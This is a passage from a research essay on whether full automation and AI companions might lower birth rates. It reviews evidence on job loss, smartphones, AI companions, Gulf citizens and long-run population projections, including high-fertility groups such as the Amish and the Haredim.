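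Lost income cannot fully explain why births fall after job loss. Tsai and colleagues note that Finnish families lost more income when the man lost his job, yet births fell more when the woman did. In Austria, Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer (2012) found that women who lost jobs through closures had 5% to 10% fewer children over the following years, and that women in white-collar jobs accounted for most of the fall. These women may have put off having children while they rebuilt their careers, and for some the delay became permanent. Full automation would remove that reason for delay.

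In the United States, men's jobs seem to affect births more than women's jobs do. Jason Lindo (2010) found that families had fewer children in total after the husband lost his job. Jessamyn Schaller (2016) found that birth rates rose when demand for men's work increased and fell by a smaller amount when demand for women's work increased. Her results imply that births would fall if demand for both fell together. But the effect of men's work probably comes largely from their pay, which a transfer could replace.

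Cesarini and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of changes in wealth or income, most of them based on job loss, and found the same difference between men and women. Higher income usually led men to marry and have more children. Many of the studies found the opposite for women, which suggests that some women have more children after losing a well-paid job because they then give up less pay by staying at home. The Finnish and Austrian results contradict this for women with careers.

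### Robots and import competition

When machines or imports replace workers across a region, they also change who is available to marry. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2019) studied American regions that lost factory jobs to Chinese competition between 1990 and 2014. Where young men's earnings fell relative to young women's, fewer people married and fewer had children. A larger share of mothers were unmarried, and more young men were idle or died early.

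Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared American regions by how many industrial robots they had adopted. Where robots spread fastest, fewer couples married, and more divorced or lived together unmarried. Married women had fewer children and unmarried women had more, so the overall birth rate did not change. The loss of marriageable men therefore need not reduce births where people are willing to have children outside marriage. It might reduce births more in East Asia, where few people have children outside marriage.

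Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz (2023) studied the effect of robots on fertility in regions of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Robots tended to lower fertility in regions that were highly industrialized, less educated or less technologically advanced. They may have raised it in prosperous, well-educated regions. A plausible explanation is that people had fewer children where robots threatened their livelihoods and more where they shared in the gains, which would support spreading the gains widely. But the prosperous regions also kept most of their jobs, so any rise in births there may reflect good work as well as higher income.

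Generative AI could affect different workers than robots did. Robots mainly took over factory work, which mostly men had done, while language models can do much of the office work that employs many women. The Finnish and Austrian results suggest that educated women who lose such jobs might postpone having children. The completed fertility of people in their twenties who lose work to AI in 2026 will not be known until the 2040s.

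### Money in a society that still works

Together, the studies of job loss suggest that lost income lowers births mainly when the man loses it, while interrupted careers lower them mainly among educated women. Fewer marriages reduce births in some places but not in others. The effect of losing the status of a job is much harder to isolate, because that would require studying people with a secure income but no work. Lottery winners don't meet this condition because most keep working, and winners in Sweden reduced their work only modestly.

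The same is true where a whole community receives payments. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compares Alaska with similar states and finds that the dividend had no effect on total employment, although it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Alaskans deciding whether to have a child still had to think about careers, childcare and the cost of housing near a job, and their friends and parents still expected adults to work. If nobody worked, those expectations might change in ways that payments to individuals cannot reproduce. Having children might become the main source of adult status, or people might stop seeing it as a normal part of adult life.

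The people who received the payments and prizes had also formed their wishes about family life in a world where people had jobs. The comfort objection is about their grandchildren, who would not remember that world and would have machine companions from childhood. The Swedish registers covered births only up to 2018, before AI companions were widely used.

The Cherokee payments provide a little evidence about a second generation, because some recipients grew up with them. Women whose communities received the money for more of their childhood had children at slightly older ages. Casino income also kept young people in education longer, which often delays parenthood, so the delay might not occur if schooling no longer led to jobs.

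## Observed birth rates, smartphones and AI companions

The United Nations puts world fertility at 2.24 children per woman, about half its level in the early 1970s. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), fertility fell between 2000 and 2025 in every region and at every level of national income. In the UN's 2024 tables, which the blogger kmoptimal summarises in *Who will make future humans?*, 102 of 237 countries and territories are still above 2.1.

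Recent national birth counts are often lower than the UN's figures. Pielke (2025), in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think*, lists several that the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde has publicised. For example, the UN's fertility rate for Colombia is about 1.6 children per woman, half a child higher than the national figure.

| Country | Children per woman | Source |
|---|---|---|
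| Chad | 5.94 | UN |
| Niger | 5.79 | UN |
| Indonesia | 2.10 | UN |
| India | 1.94 | UN |
| United States | 1.62 | UN |
| Turkey | 1.48 | Pielke |
| Iran | 1.44 | Pielke |
| Colombia | 1.06 | Pielke |
| China | 1.02 | UN |
| South Korea | 0.75 | Statistics Korea, for 2024 |

### Whether the world is already below replacement

Fernández-Villaverde, of the University of Pennsylvania, thinks global fertility fell below the replacement rate in 2023 for the first time in human history. Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren't Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024) gives his estimate for that year as 2.1 to 2.2 births per woman, and the Washington Examiner's *The world's birthrate may already be below replacement level* gives the UN's figure as 2.25.

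His estimate can be above 2.1 and still below replacement because fewer girls in poor countries live long enough to have children, which raises the world's replacement level. That level is roughly (1 + s)/q, where s is the number of boys born per girl and q is the share of girls who live that long. If s is 1.05, replacement is 2.09 when q is 98% and 2.20 when q is 93%.

The UN expects the decline in world fertility to slow, with the rate at 2.2 births per woman in 2030 and below 2.1 only around 2050. But the rate fell by 12% in the ten years to 2023, and at that pace it would reach 2.1 by about 2028. Fernández-Villaverde expects world population to start falling around 2055, whereas the UN expects a peak in 2084. His forecast nearly matches the UN's low-fertility scenario.

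In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with the journalist Derek Thompson, he said the UN is cautious because its population division spent sixty years warning of a population bomb and would be embarrassed to announce the opposite. That is a guess about motives, and the UN's forecasting record is better evidence. It forecast 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000. China's official forecasts were also far too high. Yi (2026), in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*, reports 7.92 million births there in 2025, little more than half the 14.33 million projected when the one-child policy ended.

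Forecasts were too high in East Asia, but that doesn't mean they are too high in Africa, where most of the world's high-fertility countries are and birth records are poor. Fernández-Villaverde accepts that better data could move his date to 2022 or 2024.

### Low fertility in countries that are not rich

Colombia, Iran and Turkey are much poorer than the United States but have fewer children per woman. This is evidence against comfort as the main cause of low fertility, which should produce the lowest rates in the richest and most secure countries. Thailand's rate is about 0.8, by Fernández-Villaverde's figure, and Guatemala's fell from about 3.9 to below 2 in twenty years. *A suspicious decline in birth rates points to a new culprit* adds Tunisia and Sri Lanka, where explanations for rich countries do not fit well. Fernández-Villaverde says that within the United States, rich suburban families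 now have children while poor urban families increasingly do not.

Most people in these countries lack a secure income and have little free time. Their low fertility shows that births can fall far below replacement without such comfort, but it is not evidence that comfort reduces births.

Fernández-Villaverde ranks four causes of falling birth rates. The first is a worldwide change in social norms. He thinks phones and social media contributed a lot to it, especially where women do nearly all the housework and can now see couples who live differently. The second is the growth of shops and offices, which gave women jobs and made it easier to turn down an unequal marriage. The third is an educational arms race, which keeps people studying longer and makes each child more expensive. Housing costs are last because they have risen in many countries but not all.

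Full automation would end the need for a job and might reduce competition for qualifications. It would not restore the old norms, and housing could become more expensive if land did. If he has ranked the causes correctly, the largest one would remain after automation.

The ranking is his judgement, and he admits that the theory behind it predicted a much smaller decline. In 2001, when Colombian women had nearly three children each, he would have forecast 1.7 or 1.8 each for 2026. Schooling, contraception and city life can explain a fall from six children to two. But the United States already had all three in 2000, when its rate was about 1.9 by his figure, and he calls its fall since then to 1.57 a mystery.

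### How many children people want

Surveys of young people's wishes give conflicting results. The UN Population Fund surveyed more than 108,000 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries, and in most regions the most common ideal number of children was two. Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026) reports that 72% called money and housing important barriers. The fund's director concluded that the problem is "uncertainty, not unwillingness".

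The same respondents most often said they would need financial security (88%) and stable employment (87%) before becoming parents. Full automation would end stable employment, though a reliable transfer would still provide financial security. People may want a stable job mainly for the income, in which case a transfer would do as well, but the survey could not distinguish wanting a job from wanting the income it brings.

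In China, the share of young women who wanted no children rose from about 5% in 2012 to 47% in 2023, according to Derek Thompson's report on *The Rise of Zero Fertility Desire in China* (2026), a paper by a researcher at Brown University. Politis' *The Women Defying China's Baby Push* describes the group as women aged 18 to 24. The paper uses the Chinese General Social Survey, a national survey of roughly 11,000 adults in a typical round. Its standard question is how many children people would want if there were no policy restrictions.

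Each round would include only a few hundred women of that age, so sampling alone could make the 2023 figure wrong by five or six percentage points, which is small compared with a rise of 42 points. A bigger uncertainty is whether these women will feel the same at 30. The question is also about a wish, and a young woman who answers "none" may be expressing anger at the pressure on her to marry.

Another Chinese survey, from 2017, found that only 1.4% of women of childbearing age wanted no children and 55% wanted two, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*. Many of those women were in their thirties and forties and already had children, so the two results do not contradict each other. In a survey by the recruitment site Zhaopin, nearly half of women born after 2000 planned to have no children, according to Caixin Global's *China's Youngest Adult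 Women Are Saying No to Motherhood, Report Shows* (2026). This supports the higher figure, though a recruitment site mostly reaches women who are looking for work.

Wishes of this kind do predict births. In 2016 China allowed every couple a second child, and researchers compared newly eligible women with women who had already been allowed one. VoxChina's *Why Lifting Birth Quotas Cannot Reverse Fertility Decline* estimates the effect at 0.023 extra births per eligible woman per year, or about 700,000 births a year nationally. The whole increase came from women who wanted at least two children. Removing the need to work could likewise raise births only among people who want more children.

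*Carrots and Sticks in Online Fertility Discourse in China* examined 10,226 comments on the video site Bilibili to see how people justify their choices about having children. Commenters complained about housing, insecure jobs and the lack of a suitable partner, problems that money might ease. They also mentioned the physical risks of pregnancy, unequal treatment of women, unhappy childhoods and a wish to decide their own lives, most of which a basic income would not change.

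In the Japanese government's 2025 survey, 33.0% of unmarried men and 32.4% of unmarried women aged 18 to 34 wanted no children. Both figures had risen by about nine percentage points since 2021, according to Xinhua's *Ratio of Japanese singles seeking marriage drops below 80 pct* (2026). Married couples planned an average of 1.95 children, the first time that figure had been below two.

Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, surveyed nearly 8,000 American adults. In an experiment within the survey, they described imaginary lives in which features such as a good career, a good relationship, money, a home and children varied at random, and asked people how satisfying each life would be. Childless, never-married people aged 25 to 34 thought children added much less to a life than any of the other features, and made it less satisfying if it lacked a fulfilling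 relationship.

People who had married and had children rated children positively, either because parenthood changed their minds or because people who already liked the idea of having children were more likely to become parents. The result about relationships matters most for the comfort objection, because it implies that anything that stops people forming good couples also makes them want children less.

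### Television and broadband

Brazil offers the best-known evidence that media can change family size. The television network Globo reached different parts of the country in different years between the 1960s and the 1990s. Its popular evening soap operas showed small, prosperous families, and most of the leading female characters had no children. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) compared women in the same area before and after Globo's signal arrived, using areas that did not yet have it to account for national trends.

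A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5% once her area received Globo's signal. The effect was largest among poorer women and among women in the middle or late childbearing years, who seem to have stopped having children sooner. Births had not begun to fall faster before Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the drop occurred only because the network expanded first into areas that were already modernising. Parents in areas with the signal also named babies after characters in its programmes. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no clear effect, so the stories probably mattered more than time spent watching.

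Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2019) found that broadband in Germany led highly educated women aged 25 and over to have more children, apparently because they could work from home or part time. It had no clear effect on men or less educated women. The study used the fact that old copper telephone lines could carry broadband only a few kilometres from an exchange. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites decades earlier, so a household's distance from one had little to do with its plans for children.

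In the United States, Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst (2017) found that broadband explained at least 7% of the fall in teenage births between 1999 and 2007. Teenage births are mostly unplanned, while educated women in their thirties usually plan theirs, so broadband can prevent unplanned births and also make planned ones easier. The German gain in births would disappear under full automation, since nobody would have a job to combine with a family.

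### Smartphones

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times brought the smartphone theory to a wide audience in May 2026. In the video *Why birth rates are falling everywhere all at once*, he says that birth rates in rich and middle-income countries were stable or stabilising from the 1980s to the early 2000s, then fell steeply. His most striking chart lines countries up by the date when smartphones took off in each. Do the Math's *The Smartphone Hypothesis* (2026) describes the theory as persuasive, but treats smartphones as one cause to add to a long list.

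Cohen and Tennant (2026), in *Are smartphones really to blame for declining birth rates?*, object that fertility in most countries had been declining long before phones. The chart shows births relative to the earlier trend, which removes that long decline and makes the remaining fall look sudden. It covers only a few countries, with no reason given for choosing them, and the period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic. Brazil supports their first point, since its fertility roughly halved between 1980 and the early 2000s, when Burn-Murdoch says rates were stabilising.

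The strongest evidence for the theory came out a month later, in Myers and Hooper's *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (2026). From June 2007 to February 2011, AT&T was the only American network that sold the iPhone, so people in places without AT&T mobile broadband had little reason to buy one. Myers and Hooper compared births in places with more and less AT&T coverage, weighting the places so that they resembled each other before the phone went on sale.

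Birth rates among women in their twenties fell by 15% in counties with broad access to the iPhone and by 10% in those with limited access, KRDO reports. After adjustment, access reduced births by 4.5% to 8.0% at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% at ages 20 to 24, with smaller reductions among older women. Myers and Hooper calculate that iPhones explain 33% to 52% of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44).

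Counties with good AT&T coverage might have had fewer births for other reasons, such as a harsher recession. To check this, Myers and Hooper repeated the analysis for rival networks Verizon and Sprint, which had good coverage but no iPhone, and found no effect. In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), they add that births in the rivals' areas began to fall once those networks also sold smartphones. A recession could explain this pattern only if it had been harsher where AT&T had good coverage, but not where its rivals did.

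The size of the effect is harder to believe. In the spring of 2011, about one in ten American mobile phone owners had an iPhone, according to the Pew Research Center. If one woman in ten had one and only owners were affected, a 5% fall in births across an area would mean that iPhones halved births among owners. If two in ten had one, it would mean a quarter fewer births among owners. But iPhones may also have affected people who did not own one, since a couple may not meet if either of them stays at home.

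Even if the estimate is taken at face value, the iPhone accounts for a small part of the gap between American fertility and the replacement rate. Fertility fell from 2.11 children per woman in 2007 to 1.89 in 2011, according to figures in Reason (2026). The share attributed to the iPhone, a third to a half of that fall, is about 0.07 to 0.11 children per woman. The rate dropped by a further 0.27 by 2024, after the period the AT&T comparison covers. The Reason writer regards the theory as a moral panic, and the columnist Christine Emba warns that searching for a single culprit could lead people to ignore less obvious remedies.

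#### Teenagers who stopped meeting

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, explain how a gradual fall in the price of phones could change behaviour suddenly. In their model, a teenager spends free time on the phone instead of with friends in person if:

θ ≤ β − p − α + (δ + α)m

Here θ is how much the teenager likes meeting in person, p is the price of a phone, β is the phone's basic appeal, and m is the share of teenagers already on their phones. Meeting in person is worth up to α more when everyone else does it, and the phone is worth up to δ more when everyone else is on it. Each teenager who switches to the phone therefore makes meeting in person less attractive for the rest.

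In their illustration, α is 1, β is 1.5 and δ is 2. If tastes centre on zero, only about 6% of teenagers are on their phones when the price falls to 1.5. Just below 1.46, the remaining reasons to go out disappear and nearly everyone switches to their phones. The price would have to rise above 2.54 to bring them back. A change like this would be hard to reverse even if most teenagers preferred the way things were before.

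American time diaries fit this explanation. Teenagers' in-person socialising fell from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019, while their leisure time on computers rose from 22 minutes to 96. To test for cause and effect, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compared counties by terrain, because hills make broadband and 4G networks more expensive to build. Teenage births fell more where the terrain made coverage easier. Hilly counties also differ from flat ones in other ways, including income and religion, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between rival phone networks.

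They found the same pattern in England and Wales, where conceptions among girls under 18 fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards. Contraception was free there throughout, so easier access to it is less likely to explain the faster fall. They conclude that smartphones sped up a decline that had begun for other reasons.

Births have fallen mostly among younger women. Between 2007 and 2024, American birth rates fell by 71% at ages 15 to 19, 43% at 20 to 24 and 23% at 25 to 29, barely changed at 30 to 34, and rose by 9% at 35 to 39. Across 128 countries, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found no response among women over 25, but they first subtracted each country's overall change in births, so their method would miss a fall that affected every age equally. Myers and Hooper, whose comparison does not have that problem, found small effects on older women.

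Losing only unplanned teenage births is a gain for a society and need not lower its fertility much. The comfort objection holds only if technology leads adults to forgo children they would otherwise have wanted. The smartphone studies give some evidence of this, but much less than they give for a fall in teenage births.

### AI companions

A smartphone mostly connects people with each other, whereas an AI companion can take the other person's place. Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Its definition covered any system that people used as a digital friend, and many of the teenagers had tried one only out of curiosity.

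Narrower questions give much lower figures. In a Pew survey published in early 2026, 16% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among adults, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University found in 2025 that 19% had at some time chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. The figure was 31% for young men and 23% for young women. These figures include people who tried it only once, so they don't measure how many have given up on human partners.

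Short trials find that AI companions can relieve loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit recurred each day over a week. People who feel less lonely might become more confident about meeting others, or they might have less reason to meet them.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) tested whether AI companions affect people's other relationships. They randomly assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The companion had no significant effect on people's social lives or on their relationships with family and friends. However, devoted users spend far more than ten minutes a day with their companions.

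In a larger trial in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. At the end, those who chose to use it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of conversation and whether people used text or voice, not how much they used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

None of these trials counted new couples or births. If 8% of women in the comparison group gave birth in a year, a trial would need about 70,000 women in each group to detect a 5% relative reduction. Researchers could more realistically follow users in population registers or compare areas that happened to differ in access, as they did with AT&T's coverage, though a companion that works on any phone may never create such differences. Dating and moving in together would change sooner than births and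 would be easier to measure.

Companions could differ from phones in Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model because a companion is just as good if nobody else has one, so δ would be close to zero. In their example, people switch suddenly only if δ + α is more than 1.2, and α alone is 1. People would therefore move towards companions gradually as these improved, and gradually back if they tired of them. Companions might also replace hours that people already spend on screens. They would then take little more time from meeting others, but could still make people want a partner less.

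### Citizens of the Gulf states

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have lived for two or three generations on income that depends little on their own work. Their fertility is hard to see in international tables, which usually count everyone in the country. The UN puts the United Arab Emirates at about 1.2 children per woman, one of the lowest rates in the world, but most women there are foreigners. Many are domestic workers who live with their employers and cannot bring a husband, and others go home to have children.

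The birth rate is very different when only citizens are counted. Recent national statistics show that Gulf citizens have roughly 2.5 to 3.5 children per woman, depending on the country and year. Around 1980, women in the region had between five and eight. So the birth rate among people with generous state support has fallen by about half or more, but it remains above replacement even though nearly every adult has a smartphone.

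Many of these families also have live-in nannies and housekeepers from poorer countries, who are cheap to hire and provide something like the machine childcare that could make parenthood easier. Schooling and health care are free, and several governments also pay allowances for each child or help married couples with housing. Together, this support resembles full automation's effect on parents more closely than a lottery win does. Births have still declined over a long period, though the support may have slowed the decline.

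Islam alone cannot explain why Gulf citizens still have more than two children per woman, because Iran and Turkey are also mostly Muslim and have fewer than 1.5. Family life in the Gulf may be more conservative, with stronger pressure to marry and have several children. If so, oil money would not be the reason for the higher birth rates.

Women's schooling also makes these birth rates harder to interpret. Oman's first generation of educated women grew up as the state became rich. The two changes could have affected births in opposite directions, and the national figures cannot separate their effects. Gulf women now often outnumber men at university, and in Saudi Arabia the share of women in the labour force has roughly doubled since 2017. If fertility there keeps falling as women take jobs, conflict between careers and children would be a more likely cause than idleness.

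The Gulf states differ most from a fully automated economy in that most Gulf men have jobs, many of them in government offices that could manage with fewer people. A man there usually needs a salary and a home before he can marry. The jobs pass on a share of the oil income, but they also give men a recognised place in society, so a population that received the same money without the jobs might marry less.

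## Population projections: can low fertility end in extinction?

Low fertility leads to extinction only if it continues for centuries and in every community. If F is the total fertility rate, a population that began with N₀ people has, after g generations, about:

N₀ × (F/2.1)^g

The table starts with 8.2 billion people and allows 30 years per generation.

| Children per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Generations until fewer than 1 million people | Years |
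|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95% | 185 | 5,500 |
| 1.8 | 86% | 58 | 1,750 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 22 | 670 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 12 | 360 |
| 0.8 | 38% | 9 to 10 | 280 |

At a fertility rate of 2.0, the decline to one million people would take about as long as all of written history. At 1.4, falling from one million people to two would take another 32 generations, or about 970 years, although an epidemic or other disaster could wipe out such a small population much sooner.

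### Population momentum

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, an effect that demographers call population momentum. After a period of large families, a country has many young people who will soon have children and few old people who will soon die.

Suppose a country has 200 million people under 30, 150 million aged 30 to 59 and 100 million aged 60 to 89. Everyone has children at 30 and dies at 90, and fertility suddenly drops to 1.4. Over the next 30 years the youngest group has 133 million children while the oldest group dies, so the population rises from 450 million to 483 million. It then falls to 422 million after 60 years and 281 million after 90.

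Momentum later shrinks the population. If fertility returned to replacement after those 90 years, the population would still fall to 178 million, because there would be so few young people by then. The UN estimates that births worldwide peaked in 2014, but because of momentum, both the UN and Fernández-Villaverde expect the world's population to peak decades later.

### Low fertility for centuries

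Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, account for momentum by following each age group in 236 countries. They use the UN's projection until 2100. After that, they assume that every country's fertility moves by 3% every five years towards a common level and that life expectancy rises to 100. If the common level is 1.4 children per woman, the world's population falls to 1 billion in 2370. The simple formula puts this at about 2180, because it applies the low rate at once and ignores momentum.

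About 120 billion people have been born so far. Geruso and Spears calculate in *With a Whimper* that if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more would follow. About four fifths of all human births would then already have happened. Births would fall below 10 million a year in 2445, for the first time since about 800 BC. At 1.2 children per woman this would happen in 2280, and at 1.8 in 2660.

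Geruso and Spears worry that a small population would have too few scientists and engineers to protect itself from a disaster, though they do not expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. Full automation could supply the missing expertise, provided the machines still served people.

They also reject the common assumption that fertility will settle near two. No one decides the average for a population, and people's reasons for having children have little to do with whether births match deaths. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for 50 years. Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with reliable records where completed fertility had fallen below 1.9 among women born since 1950. It has not risen above 2 again in any of them.

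In a later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) conclude that low fertility is likely to persist. In a commentary described by IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois likewise find no support in the data for the idea that fertility rebounds as societies develop.

This record is good evidence about the next few decades but weak evidence about the next twenty generations. Women born in 1950 finished having children in the 1990s, so the record covers only about one generation since then. The 27 countries also went through similar changes in education, work and contraception at around the same time, so they are not 27 independent tests. Completed fertility has risen before, from about 2.0 children each for English women born in 1920 to about 2.4 for those born in 1935, who became mothers during the baby boom.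 Geruso and Spears themselves cite an estimate that world fertility has a 10% chance of being at or above replacement in 2300.

Automation could remove one possible cause of a recovery in births. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) considers a world where depopulation lowers living standards. People would then have fewer attractive alternatives to parenthood, so births might rise again. This would not happen if machines kept life comfortable. Dougan offers no evidence that hardship would raise births, and Colombia and Thailand have very low fertility without being rich. Still, the argument explains why people in a shrinking population might never feel an urgent need to change.

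### The 2394 forecast

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, give a much earlier date than these projections suggest. They use the child-adult ratio, which is the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. This ratio fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and they assume it will fall by another 7.5% every five years. Under this assumption, the world would have 2.8 billion people in 2124 and 360 million in 2174. No one would be under 20 by 2284, and the last person would die by 2394.

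The date depends on fertility continuing to fall long after it has become extremely low. If the total fertility rate fell in step with the ratio from 2.3 in 2024, it would be about 0.5 in 2124 and 0.1 in 2224, or one child for every ten women. A constant percentage decline can fit half a century of data and still give absurd results over two centuries. Extended backwards, this trend gives about 5 children per woman in 1974, which is close to the true figure, but 11 in 1924 and more than 50 in 1824.

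Swanson and Tayman argue that countries with low fertility are unlikely to return to replacement level. Even if they are right, fertility could stop falling at a low level. Dougan assumes that it levels off at about 1.35 children per woman and finds that the population falls to one million in 2700 and to one person in 3607. That is some 1,200 years after Swanson and Tayman's date. If fertility levels off at 0.6, the population falls to one million in 2327.

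### Families that have many children

All these projections leave out the possibility that communities with large families will gradually replace the rest. The earlier example of a common fund starts with 1% of people in a community that averages four children per woman, while everyone else averages 1.4, and all children stay in the group they were born into. The minority becomes the larger group after about 4.4 generations, or 130 years.

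The result changes if many children leave the community. Suppose 60% stay, and those who leave have 1.4 children like everyone else. The community still grows, but only by 14% per generation, because 0.6 × 4/2.1 is 1.14. Its former members keep joining the majority, so the community levels off at about 38% of the population. World population falls to about 900 million after nine generations, and takes about 800 years to return to 8.2 billion.

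Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Research Note*, show that a community no one joins from outside grows only if the share of children who stay, multiplied by its fertility relative to replacement, is greater than 1. If fertility is 4 and only half the children stay, the result is 0.5 × 4/2.1, or about 0.95, so the community shrinks as well. Humanity then eventually dies out, but it takes about 3,600 years to fall below one million, compared with 670 years if all women average 1.4 children.

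| Children per woman | Share of children who must stay for the community to grow |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | More than 84% |
| 3 | More than 70% |
| 4 | More than 53% |
| 5 | More than 42% |
| 6.2 | More than 34% |

#### Inherited fertility

Selection can also raise fertility without closed communities, if people from large families tend to have large families themselves. Suppose five women have one child each and five have three. The average woman has two children, but 15 of the 20 children grow up in families with three children, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5. If children partly take after their parents, the next generation will have slightly more than two children each on average.

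Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add this effect to the UN's method. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families usually put it between 0.2 and 0.4 for fertility in modern populations, and Collins and Page use 0.3. World fertility in their model is 2.21 at the end of the century, compared with 1.82 without the effect, and there are 12.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. In the model, fertility changes in each generation by:

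h² × (θ − f)

Here h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child grows up in. Collins and Page assume a distribution of family sizes in which θ is always f + 1. In their model, fertility in countries that already have small families therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, however low it starts. Starting from 1.4 children per woman, it would pass replacement in about 70 years.

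This assumption makes extinction impossible in the model, but recent birth rates don't fit it. Under the model, American fertility should have risen by about 0.1 children per woman since 2011, but it has fallen by more than 0.25. Collins and Page accept that cultural change could speed up or slow down the rise they predict. Genes could still be pushing fertility slowly upwards while schooling, phones and changing norms push it down faster.

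Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) model how inheritance and culture together affect fertility. In their model, people inherit a preference for more or fewer children from their parents but learn ways of life from others. When a way of life with small families appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. People who still want many children then leave more descendants, and fertility eventually recovers. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, explains that low fertility lasts in such models if people invent new ways of life faster than selection can respond.

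The strongest theoretical reason to think that AI might prevent a recovery is that selection takes several generations to favour people who resist a particular temptation, whereas AI developers can release a more appealing companion or game every few months. But people who resist one kind of machine entertainment might also resist the next, for example because their religion forbids all such entertainment. Selection could then favour people who refuse such technology altogether.

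Arenberg and colleagues argue that a population can shrink even when some families remain large and their daughters tend to inherit high fertility. In one of their examples, women in the high-fertility group have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay in the group, while other women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom join it. The total population still declines, but only by about 1.3% per generation once each group's share of the population stabilizes. At that rate, it would take around 20,000 years to fall from 8.2 billion to one million.

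Their evidence about falling fertility is more worrying. Births fell among women in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education and type of settlement. In the United States, completed fertility was about 20% lower for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among both religious and non-religious women. If every high-fertility group eventually falls below replacement, the population will shrink no matter how many children stay in those groups.

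People from large families tend to have more children, but so far this tendency has been too weak to offset the decline in fertility. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by the economist Tom Vogl that, in populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences between families raise average fertility by only 4%, for example from 1.40 to 1.46. In France, the link between parents' and children's family size weakened by about half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* But most studies of other rich countries found that the link was stable or growing stronger.

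*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) is more optimistic. It simulates groups that pass their culture on to their children and concludes that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country. Its forecast of total population is less convincing, because it depends on how people are grouped. The US population grows when the model divides people by religion but shrinks when it divides them by race. The projection by religion also uses births to women who have already finished having children, so it reflects the higher fertility of past decades.

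### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group that restricts modern technology, are the closest match to the high-retention example. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates their North American population at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Families average five or more children, and at least 85% of children join the church as adults. The population has recently grown by about 3.1% a year.

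If the Amish kept growing at that rate and everyone else shrank by a third every 30 years, the two groups would be equal in about 220 years, at some 400 million each. Geruso and Spears doubt that such a large group could stay united or find room to live without changing its ways. An Amish population of 400 million could hardly live mainly in small rural settlements. But the Amish could prevent extinction if they had enough children who stayed in the community, even if they never became a majority and stopped having five children.

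The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are projected to become a larger share of Israel's population even though their fertility has fallen. The Israel Democracy Institute estimated in 2025 that they numbered 1.45 million, or 14.3% of the population, and had 6.5 children per woman, according to Israel National News. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs counts 1.26 million and puts fertility at 6.1, a 43-year low, according to Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. Official projections put the Haredim at 24.4% of the population by 2050, while the Israel Democracy Institute expects about 22%.

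All Israel News reports that Haredi fertility fell from about 7.3 children per woman to 6.2 in two decades. It attributes the fall to housing and living costs, more attention to women's well-being, and more women with degrees. At the same percentage rate of decline, Haredi fertility would reach replacement in about 130 years. This is another extrapolation, but it shows that present family sizes may not last into later centuries.

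Few Haredim seem to leave. *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel* (Lesage and Smerkovich, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of Jewish Israelis were raised Haredi and had become less observant. The share is higher among those raised Haredi, since they are only part of the Jewish population. If they were a tenth of Jewish adults, for instance, up to one in ten of them would have left. Even then, at six children per woman, the community would grow rapidly.

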